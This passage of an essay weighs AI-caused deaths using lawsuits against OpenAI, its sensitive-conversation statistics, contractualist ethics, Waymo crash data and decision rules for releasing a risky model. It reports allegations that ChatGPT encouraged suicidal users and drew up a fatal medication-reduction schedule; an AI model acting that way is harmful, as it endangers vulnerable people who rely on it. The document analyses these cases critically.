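Much of what each side says could be true at once. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and give dangerous encouragement at other times, and someone who was already at risk can still die because of what a chatbot told them. A jury would have to read the conversations and decide whether ChatGPT contributed enough to make OpenAI liable. An encyclopedia entry, *Raine v. OpenAI*, described the case as ongoing in March 2026, and no verdict had been reported by early December.

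By then, OpenAI faced many similar claims. In February, the Superior Court of California grouped at least five other lawsuits to be handled by one court (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in a single week in October. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

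### 1.2 million people a week

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the figure amounts to about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out. A lawsuit over a single death could not reveal that number. Even a rare failure matters with this many people, since a chatbot that responded dangerously to one in 1,000 of them would do so about 1,200 times a week.

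The estimate is rough. OpenAI warns that it may change materially as its methods improve, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 800,000 users, or 0.1%, discuss suicidal plans in a given week. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 wrongly, for a total of 1.2 million.

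A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are in danger over a year. The total is 1.2 million if the same people have such conversations every week, and 62 million if different people have them each week.

Some of the people in the lawsuits would not appear in the 0.15%. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then died by suicide. Even if his conversations with ChatGPT led to her death, a percentage of users would not count her. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge let a separate suit over Soelberg's death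 go ahead in April.

Most importantly, the rate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any difference. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year, but the share of users who discuss suicide could be 0.15% in either case.

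OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can be a supportive space and can guide people toward friends, family or professionals. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's answers, and estimates that answers falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm became 65% less common. In test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the share of answers that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%. Because of that selection, the remaining 9% can't be used as the new model's failure rate for the 1.2 million people.

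These results are good evidence that the answers improved, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about which answers were desirable. But the results measure the quality of answers, and OpenAI's post does not estimate how many deaths ChatGPT causes or prevents. Lawsuits can't provide that estimate, because people whose lives were saved by a chatbot have no reason to sue.

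### Eighty expected deaths

Suppose we did know the risk. Imagine that using a chatbot for a year gives each of 800 million people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying because of it. The expected number of deaths is

800,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 80

If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about *e*⁻⁸⁰, or 2 in 10³⁵. In 95% of years, between about 63 and 98 people would die. The company can therefore be practically certain that it will kill somebody, even though the risk to each user is small enough to reasonably ignore.

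This chatbot would easily pass a cost-benefit analysis. The US Transportation Department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so a one-in-ten-million annual risk of death costs each user $1.42. If the average user gets more than $1.42 worth of help a year with homework, recipes and office work, the benefits exceed the cost of 80 deaths.

However, the risk would not really be the same for everyone. The same 80 deaths could be spread in very different ways:

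| People who bear the risk | Number of people | Risk to each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 million | 1 in 10 million | 80 |
| Users who show signs of suicidal planning | 1.2 million | 1 in 15,000 | 80 |
| Users whose conversations have become dangerous | 8,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 |

The expected number of deaths and the average risk across all users are the same in every row. But it would be seriously misleading to tell someone in the last group, whose risk is one in 100, that the chatbot carries a one-in-ten-million risk. Help with homework could be worth a one-in-ten-million chance of death, but hardly a one-in-100 chance. The company could therefore pass a cost-benefit test for its users as a whole while exposing the 8,000 who most need protection to a risk that outweighs the benefit to them.

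### Judging by the risk or by the death

In contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a death. An act is wrong, on this view, if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob has a very strong objection to being killed, while each of the others has only a weak objection to leaving him alone. Contractualists compare these objections one person at a time, so killing Bob is wrong however many people would benefit.

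It is harder to say what contractualists should think about the 80 deaths, because nobody knows in advance who will die. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections before or after the harm.

Ex ante contractualists judge by each person's prospects beforehand. In the version where everyone faces the same risk, each user can object only to a one-in-ten-million chance of death, and that objection is weaker than the objection to giving up a useful product. The company may therefore offer the chatbot. Ex post contractualists judge by the harm they expect to result. Somebody will almost certainly die, and that person's objection has the full weight of a death even though nobody knows yet who it will be. If the other users would lose only convenience, the company should not offer the chatbot.

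*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes in detail an example that the philosopher Johann Frick uses to defend the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. A second vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

For one of the children, Ann, a healthy life might be worth 10, a life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine would then be worth 8 to her and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anybody who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child. About 1,000 of them will probably die, but Frick can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's best interest. An ex post contractualist would have to choose the first vaccine and leave a million children with a paralyzed leg,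 because at least one child would almost certainly die if they all received the second.

The main objection to the ex ante view is that it can require letting many people die to save one. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a choice between saving Ted, a Californian, from certain death and saving 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Before the lottery, each New Yorker has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. On the ex ante view, Ted therefore has the strongest objection to being left to die, so we should save him and let the 800 die.

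Frick accepts that his theory gives the wrong answer in cases like this and adds a separate reason to care about how many people benefit. Francis replies that if this added reason can give the right answers by itself, the rest of the theory is unnecessary. Frick might say that fairness to individuals still matters when the numbers are close, but he would then need to explain how close they must be.

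Rüger uses another example to argue that the ex ante view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victim is. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you have to choose between letting him kill the one in the weakest box and letting him injure the other 25, which would reduce the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the glass is opaque, each hostage has a 25/26 chance of being in one of the other boxes. Sacrificing whoever is in the weakest box then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if you save that person. The ex ante view therefore recommends the sacrifice, even though the person in the weakest box has just as much to lose as when you could see who it was.

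For chatbots, this criticism suggests that a company could weaken its users' objections by not finding out which of them are in danger. Frick can answer that companies must make reasonable efforts to find out, since he excuses ignorance only when learning more would be too burdensome. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* avoids the problem in another way, by discounting people's objections according to the objective risk they face rather than what others happen to know. The danger from a chatbot may depend heavily on a user's existing state of mind, so on this view someone could have a strong objection before the company noticed anything wrong.

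The ex ante view doesn't necessarily favor OpenAI in the Raine case. If its systems had detected how serious Adam's conversations were, as his parents allege, the relevant risk was his own given that information, not the average across 800 million people. In that case, Frick could not tell Adam's parents that continuing the conversations had been in their son's best interest.

### Why the other view forbids so much

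The ex post view has the opposite problem of forbidding too many ordinary activities. Endörfer discusses people who live under a flight path, never fly, and each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of being hit by a piece of a plane. If ten million people live there, about ten will be hit. If some of those ten die, their objections outweigh every passenger's interest in a faster journey, so the airlines would have to stop flying that route. Similar reasoning could rule out a vaccine that prevents a serious but nonfatal disease in 100 million children but carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing each child.

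Oddly, an ex post contractualist's verdict also depends on how many customers a company has. A chatbot with 8,000 users and a one-in-ten-million risk to each has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing anybody in a year, so an ex post contractualist could discount the risk and allow the chatbot. But if 100,000 companies each offered such a chatbot to different users, the total would again be 800 million users and about 80 deaths. A large company could avoid the objection by splitting itself up, unless contractualists judged all the companies together, as Anthropic did when it measured absolute risk across the industry.

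Endörfer defends the ex post view but softens it in two ways. If a harm can be compensated, full compensation removes the victim's objection. If people will die whatever we do, we may choose the policy under which fewer die. For example, ambulances may run red lights if doing so will kill one person and save two, but not to deliver cold medicine.

Because death cannot be compensated, the ex post view would require a company whose chatbot kills 80 people a year to show that more people would die if it shut the chatbot down. Helping people draft emails faster would not justify those deaths, but preventing 200 suicides could. Whether it is permissible to offer ChatGPT at all could therefore depend on the missing estimate of how many deaths it prevents. This seems too strict for a product that is useful to hundreds of millions of people, but the view is right that no amount of saved office time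 can make up for a death.

### Is it a bias to care about Adam Raine?

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a "statistical life" in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that many people will send small donations if a six-year-old girl needs an operation to live until Christmas. But few will cry or give money if they hear that, without a sales tax, hospitals will deteriorate and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths.

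In 2009, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler considered whether to spend limited money on treating people who already had AIDS or on preventing more infections. They argued that all human lives have equal worth, so there is no sound moral reason to give priority to identified people. If prevention saves more lives, preferring treatment because we can see the patients lets more people die. Frick disputes their conclusion in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, but he doesn't base his objection on sympathy for identified patients.

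An example about a mine shows Frick's reason. A miner called Jones will die unless we pay for a rescue. We could instead spend the money on safety improvements that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and the improvements would lower each other miner's risk by only two percentage points.

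Rüger replies that this would justify saving Jones because he has the most to lose, not because we know who he is. The reply is convincing. If Jones and an unknown colleague were both certain to die, knowing Jones's name would give us no reason to rescue him first. And Frick himself thinks we should let Jones die if there are 1,000 other miners and the safety improvements would save an average of 20 lives.

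A company could make the same mistake as Schelling's donors. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between a change that would prevent one death like those in the best-known lawsuits and a change to ChatGPT's medical answers that would prevent five deaths nobody would trace to the chatbot. Choosing the first because journalists had written about similar deaths would be a bias, and it would also help the company avoid bad publicity.

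Nobody can rescue Adam Raine, so paying attention to his death doesn't have to mean giving him priority over someone else. An identified death can also reveal what a death rate leaves out. Lawyers can read the conversations, ask what OpenAI's systems detected and find out whether its engineers had a safer design available. This wouldn't show whether ChatGPT saves more people than it kills, because deaths that lead to lawsuits are not a random sample of conversations.

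### What damages can repair

Even if the Raines win, no payment can compensate Adam. In California, a wrongful death award can cover the parents' loss of financial support and their son's companionship, but not their grief. The survival action covers losses Adam suffered before he died and can include punitive damages, but that money would also go to other people.

Damages can still do some good. They can pay for a family's care, make a company admit in its accounts that something went wrong, and give it a financial reason to prevent more deaths. A court can also order a company to change its product. Tech Justice Law describes a related suit, over the death of a user named Joshua, that seeks such an order as well as money. The order may do more for future users than any payment, but it also comes too late to help Joshua.

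The size of the award should not depend on how unlikely the death seemed beforehand. Endörfer shows why with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate him and that everyone under the flight path has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The airline could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or it could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterward. Both plans have the same expected value for each person. If the airline raised the advance payment to a dollar, people who care only about expected money would prefer the second plan. But it would be callous to refuse Jeb compensation for his arm because he had already received a dollar.

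In the chatbot example, the company could pay $1.42 to every user or $14.2 million to the families of each of the 80 people who die. Either plan costs about $1.14 billion. The company could also argue that it owes nothing, because users already receive a free service worth more than $1.42. This is the airline's argument, and a bereaved family would have good reason to reject it. Paying the families is better, but Endörfer adds that even full payment does not excuse all conduct. Firing a gun at strangers' legs would be unacceptable even if the shooter covered all their losses.

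Edelson told Fortune that he expected to prove that rushing ChatGPT to market raised OpenAI's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars "but it cost Adam his life". The accusation resembles the popular version of the Ford Pinto memo, though Edelson did not say that OpenAI had put a dollar value on a death. If he can prove it, the gain to shareholders would help explain why the company took the risk, but it could not count as a benefit to Adam.

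### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also kill people, but we can estimate how many people would have died without them. The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used such estimates to argue against waiting until the cars were nearly perfect. Their *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios they modeled. In one, Americans can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035. In the other, regulators make everyone wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars.

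Introducing self-driving cars early saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, about 520,000 more than the 580,000 saved by introducing them late. Early introduction saves more because people start switching sooner and the cars learn from driving more miles. It saves more lives in the long run in every scenario, but in the near term only in most of them. In the other scenarios, early introduction would cause some additional deaths at first in exchange for saving more lives later.

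The argument depended on a forecast. Consumers could not in fact buy such cars in 2020, and nobody yet knew how quickly they would improve. Kalra also recognized that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Kalra thought the best policy was probably between releasing cars barely better than average and waiting for near perfection. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the research.

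There is now a record of actual driving to check. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The following figures come from its published rates and counts:

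| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Someone is injured | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| A pedestrian is injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A cyclist is injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

With only three crashes, some of the 95% reduction could be luck. But even if Waymo's true rate would average nine such crashes over this distance, the reduction would still be about 85%. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo can't improve them by blaming other drivers.

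Waymo did the analysis itself and acknowledges that no comparison between its cars and human drivers is perfect. It adjusted the human figures for the streets where its cars drive most and left out freeways. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver would be smaller. On the other hand, Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while people often don't report theirs. Waymo raised the human figures for injuries in general to allow for this, but not the figures for serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage on serious injuries look smaller than it is.

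The data on deaths alone are much weaker. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few to estimate how much its cars reduce deaths. The evidence that they save lives comes mainly from the large fall in serious crashes. This is a reasonable inference, because the kinds of collisions that injure people also kill them.

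The expected-value argument is still far stronger for Waymo than for ChatGPT. Police and companies record serious car crashes, and there are decades of data on how often human drivers have them. Nobody records the suicides that a chatbot prevents, and there is no agreed figure for how many of its users would have died without it. For driverless cars, we can also compare deaths prevented with deaths caused, whereas counting ChatGPT's help with office work as a benefit means weighing it against lives.

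Both kinds of contractualist can accept this argument. If driverless cars lower the risk to each pedestrian, Frick can tell every pedestrian, including those who never ride in one, that the cars are in their interest. If the cars also reduce deaths, Endörfer can defend them in the same way as ambulances. The two would be less likely to agree if the cars made most streets safer but one neighborhood more dangerous, because people there could object that their own risk had gone up.

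### The people a safer car still kills

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year, and driverless cars would kill ten. The ten may not be among the 100. A driverless car might fail to recognize an unusual wheelchair that any human driver would have noticed, and kill someone who would otherwise have lived to old age. That person loses everything rather than getting a smaller share of the benefit, but in the net total of 90 lives saved, their death only cancels out someone else's survival.

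The city should still prefer the driverless cars. If it kept human drivers to avoid killing the ten, it would let 100 others die, and their lives matter just as much. But the company owes the ten people's families compensation and an honest account of what happened. When asked why its car hit someone, it should not answer that its cars are 90% safer on average.

The company also owes other people on the road any further precautions it can reasonably take. Endörfer discusses a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, under which people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. If a cheap software update would have prevented five of the ten deaths, the company cannot excuse itself by pointing to the 90 lives it saved, because it could have saved 95. The Raines argue similarly, alleging that OpenAI could already block conversations about copyrighted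 material but chose not to block those about self-harm. If they are right, ChatGPT's benefits to other users are no defense, because OpenAI could have ended Adam's conversations and kept nearly all of those benefits.

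## Precaution and expected utility applied to one release decision

A company that can prevent deaths with a cheap software update has an easy decision. The decision is harder when the only precaution is to hold the product back, because the people it would have helped then lose that benefit.

Suppose an AI developer can release a powerful model now or delay it until the safeguards are better. Release has a 99% chance of going well, with a utility of +100, and a 1% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, with a utility of −5,000. Delay has a guaranteed utility of +30, which includes the value of whatever the developer would learn by waiting. These utilities already reflect how bad the catastrophe would be and how much people would gain from having the model sooner.

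The expected utility of release is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = +49

so somebody who maximizes expected utility releases the model. Four more cautious rules lead to delay. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A fixed limit bars any option with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The last rule is for a developer who knows only that the risk lies somewhere between 0.1% and 3%, and who judges each option by the least favorable estimate in that range.

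| Rule | Release | Delay | Choice | Highest risk at which the rule allows release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +49 | +30 | Release | 1.37% |
| Maximin | −5,000 | +30 | Delay | None |
| Risk-weighted, with probabilities squared | −1.5 | +30 | Delay | 0.69% |
| Limit of 0.1% | 1% risk | No risk | Delay | 0.1% |
| Worst estimate | −53 | +30 | Delay | 1.37%, at the top of the range |

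Whether most rules favor delay depends on the numbers used. If the risk were 0.5%, the risk-weighted rule would also favor release. The last column is more informative because it shows how much risk each rule would accept for the same benefits. With maximin excluded, the most permissive rule accepts about 14 times as much risk as the strictest.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, start with the worst outcome, since the developer will do at least that well. Then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that much better. The example has only one improvement, the 5,100 between −5,000 and +100. Expected utility multiplies it by 0.99, which gives +49. If *r* squares the probability, the result is

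−5,000 + 0.99² × 5,100 ≈ −1.5

Squaring a 99% chance of success has nearly the same effect as doubling the 1% chance of failure.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends this extra weight with the example of choosing a career. You have a 10% chance of succeeding as a musician, which is worth 10 to you, and a 99% chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which is worth 1. Music has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99, but if you square the probabilities, law scores 0.98 and music 0.1. Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, because knowing how much you value each outcome and how likely it is doesn't settle whether you should play it safe. Whether to play it safe matters most for gambles that people take only once. If you could repeat a gamble thousands of times, good and bad luck would mostly even out, and cautious people would choose much as bold people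 do.

Unlike a would-be musician, who mainly risks her own future, a developer takes risks for everyone. Buchak argues that when we do not know how other people feel about a risk, we should choose as if they were as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

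Buchak applies this to climate policy. In her example, allowing unlimited emissions gives future people a 5% chance of −10,000 and otherwise +500, while strict limits give them a 1% chance of −10,000 and otherwise 0. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 compared with −100. But if *r* raises probabilities to the power of 2.5, which is close to the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable, unlimited emissions score about −764 and strict limits about −248. Future people cannot tell us how cautious they are, so Buchak would choose the limits. With the same function, releasing the AI model scores about −27.

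Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not told the developer what risks they would accept either. However, Buchak's principle treats people harmed by a risk differently from people who miss out on a benefit, and she admits she does not know why this asymmetry exists. The asymmetry is easy to accept when caution makes someone late for work, but harder to accept when it delays a model that would have helped to cure somebody's disease.

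Her rule also violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of expected utility theory. The principle says that if you should choose an option supposing some event happens, and also supposing it doesn't, then you should choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that people who depart from expected utility will sometimes pay to avoid information, or make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. A developer deciding whether to run another safety test should worry about this. Buchak's answer is to evaluate whole plans instead of individual choices.

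### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this form, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to prevent it. Under the strong form, uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so we must take precautions against any serious harm we cannot rule out.

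The strong form of the precautionary principle requires delaying the release. The weak form changes nothing for a developer who already calculates expected utility, because that calculation includes the 1% risk whether or not every expert agrees with it.

Some opponents of precaution want regulators to apply an "innovation principle" to AI. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, since both require regulators to count the losses from both wrongly blocking a safe technology and wrongly allowing a dangerous one. In the release decision, blocking a safe model loses 70 and the model has a 99% chance of being safe, so the expected loss from blocking is 69.3. Allowing a dangerous model loses 5,030 and the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss from release is 50.3. Release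 is therefore better by 19, as in the expected-utility calculation. The weak principles agree because both amount to doing that calculation properly, so the real dispute is about the strong form.

Maximin is one way to make the strong form precise. The economist John Harsanyi criticized it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would use maximin to choose its basic institutions. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a plane, which might crash. Death is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires staying in New York however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job, and it would likewise rule out ever crossing a street.

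Rawls had not recommended maximin for daily life, though. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on Rawls's remarks in a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, which proposes using maximin only under four conditions:

- the decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the best guaranteed minimum
- the alternatives to the cautious option have outcomes they could not accept
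- all the outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities

The Chicago job fails at least two of these tests, because airlines have good safety records and the New Yorker cares a lot about the better job. Gardiner's last condition is meant to exclude far-fetched fears. Neil Manson had pointed out in 2002 that someone could oppose cutting greenhouse gases by arguing that the cuts might cause a depression and then a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on excluding such fears.

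The original release decision also fails Gardiner's first test, since the developer knows that the risk is 1%. It may fail the second as well, because +100 is much better than +30. If a successful release were worth only +31, the developer would have almost nothing to gain beyond the guaranteed +30, and maximin would look sensible. But expected utility would also favor delay at any risk above about 0.02%. This supports Harsanyi's argument that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only when expected utility leads to the same choice or one nearly as good.

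Gardiner's conditions could still help a developer that has no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and so can't calculate an expected utility. The developer may still know that the gain is small and the possible loss is enormous. Maximin is then a shortcut to the answer that an expected-utility calculation would give under most plausible probabilities.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. AI developers also take different kinds of precautions, such as hosting a model before publishing its weights or giving defenders early access. But a developer that has taken all of them must still decide whether to release the model.

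### When nobody knows the probability

Economists distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes but not say how likely they are. Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921. In *We simply do not know* (2024), Cass Sunstein writes that some people regard the danger of AI causing human extinction as uncertain in this sense.

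A Lawfare article on AI regulation applies maximin to such cases. It reports a widely held view among scholars of regulation that precaution may be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm" that nobody can quantify. Sunstein is more doubtful, because eliminating the worst case may mean giving up large benefits or creating new dangers that are just as uncertain. The word "nontrivial" is also a problem for the argument, because a regulator who can tell a trivial risk from a nontrivial one knows something about its probability, which maximin does not use.

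The developer can express the risk as a range instead of a single probability. If the range is 0.1% to 3%, release is worth between about +95 and −53. Under Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which judges each option by its worst estimate, the developer should delay. The developer could also average the range into a single number, but the answer depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is 1.55%, at which release is worth about +21 and delay is better. The geometric average, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, is about 0.55%, at which release is worth about +72.

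The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other responses. The first is that there is no fact about what the developer ought to do when different estimates favor different options. The second permits an option if at least one estimate in the range supports it. A developer using the second rule could release the model, since release is worth more than +30 at every estimate below 1.37%. This rule suits a company that already wants to release, and it gives little guidance because it almost always permits both options.

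The worst-estimate rule has the opposite weakness, because anyone who can get a pessimistic number into the range can block the release. If one adviser says 10%, the worst case falls to −410, even if a hundred others say 0.1%. Developers can also abuse the rule by deciding whose estimates count. The rule works best if someone independent sets the range before the developer knows which answer it needs.

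All of these methods assume that someone has listed the catastrophe as a possible outcome. According to the encyclopedia, a person may be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concepts to describe it, or because it did not occur to them. It gives the example of neolithic people trying to foresee how their actions would affect the 21st century. A range from 0.1% to 3% covers disagreement about a known danger but includes nothing for an unknown one, so a developer in a new field has some reason to leave a margin. Delay would need a margin too, because it can also go wrong in ways that nobody has imagined.

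### Is any chance of disaster small enough?

Expected utility theory's continuity axiom rules out treating any harm as so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of it. Given a good outcome, a middling one and a disaster, continuity implies that some chance of disaster is small enough to make a gamble between the good outcome and the disaster better than getting the middling one for certain.

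Expected utility favors release if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.37%. If the catastrophe were a thousand times as bad, with a utility of −5 million, the limit would be about one in 71,000. At −5 trillion, it would be one in 71 billion. A worse catastrophe always lowers the limit, but the limit stays above zero as long as the disutility is finite.

Someone who thinks no benefit can outweigh any risk of the catastrophe would delay the release at any risk above zero, even one in a trillion, but would release if the risk were exactly zero. An arbitrarily small change in probability can therefore reverse the decision, which violates the continuity axiom. Harsanyi called it extremely irrational to let a very unlikely outcome wholly determine a decision, no matter how small its probability.

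The continuity axiom implies only that some chance of extinction is small enough to accept for the sake of some benefit, not that any risk people actually face is that small. Adrian Kent's proposed limit on the risk of destroying the Earth, about one in a million billion per year, is consistent with the axiom. So a person who thinks that no realistic benefit could justify today's risks from AI can keep the axiom by giving extinction an enormous but finite disutility.

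The alternatives cause problems even for people who want to be very cautious. One is to give the disaster a utility of minus infinity. *How to Model Lexical Priority*, by the philosopher Martin Smith (2025), considers a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the last. But if the patient's death has a utility of minus infinity, all three medicines come out equally bad, because any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity. Likewise, a developer would have no reason to prefer an AI model with a 1% risk of extinction to one with a 50% risk.

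Smith describes a better method that uses more than one number for each outcome. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). We compare the first numbers and look at the second only if the first are equal, just as dictionaries order words by first letter and then by second. No number of headaches can then outweigh a death. The doctor can rank the medicines properly, because their first numbers are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001. The drawback is that nobody may drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone, and under this method even a tiny chance of death matters more than any headache.

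Ordinary maximin can't rank the medicines either, since the worst case is death with all of them. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, fixes this by letting Buchak's function give infinite weight to the worst outcome. The new rule still puts the worst case first, but it always ranks a smaller chance of the same disaster above a larger one. It doesn't help with Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, because the New Yorker would still have to refuse a better job to avoid any chance of a crash.

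Defenders of precaution have looked for a formal rule without these problems. Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that some precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other widely accepted principles of choice. Defenders replied that the principle was meant for cases where probabilities are unknown or values have no common scale, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends Peterson's results to such cases. Buchak's rule avoids the contradiction because it always counts moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one as an improvement. That makes it the most promising of the cautious rules, although it allows even a catastrophe to be traded off against benefits.

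### A fixed limit and the problem of adding up

A risk threshold such as the 0.1% limit may permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) raises this problem when it considers how to apply an absolute prohibition if we are unsure whether an act would violate it. Forbidding every act with any chance of violating it would rule out nearly everything, while a prohibition limited to certain violations would almost never apply. A threshold in between looks like a sensible compromise because it ignores tiny risks and refuses large ones, but it creates the problem with combined acts.

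*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) gives the standard example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting them. You may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is endangering others innocently, and you are not certain what the skiers know. Each skier's chance of being innocent is just under the threshold at which shooting becomes forbidden, so you may shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both. If a single bullet could hit both skiers, you would be forbidden to fire it, although you would be allowed to fire two bullets one after the other.

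AI releases have the same structure. A model with a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe is under the 0.1% limit, and so is a second model with the same chance. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 0.16%, which exceeds the limit. A company could therefore release the models a month apart but not on the same day.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 that the threshold should apply separately to each person whose rights are at stake. You could then shoot both skiers, because neither faces too high a risk of being wronged. Huemer objects that this would favor exposing a huge number of people to risks just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if somebody in the larger group was sure to suffer. The proposal also doesn't help if several acts threaten the same person. Each release of a dangerous AI model exposes the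 same eight billion people, so each person's risk adds up across releases.

Whether a risk falls below a limit can also depend on how people divide it into outcomes. If ten out of ten million pills are poisoned, the chance of handing a friend a poisoned one is one in a million. Under a rule that lets you ignore any outcome less likely than one in five million, you can't ignore that risk. But if you treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and you can ignore all ten. A developer could do the same by dividing a 1% risk of catastrophe into 20 scenarios of 0.05% each and saying that every scenario was below the limit.

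Smith, who discusses a similar pile of pills, suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal rather than those that are improbable. Picking any particular pill is not abnormal, so people could no longer dismiss the danger by considering each poisoned pill separately. But people need experience to know what is normal, and unlike with pills, they have very little experience with AI systems more capable than any before.

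A simpler remedy for AI is to limit the total risk of catastrophe from all of a developer's models over a fixed period. Under a limit of 0.1% a year, a company that used 0.08% in January would have 0.02% left for the rest of the year. It could not get around the limit by splitting a release into stages or a danger into scenarios. But a very valuable model might have to wait because an earlier, less valuable one had used up the allowance.

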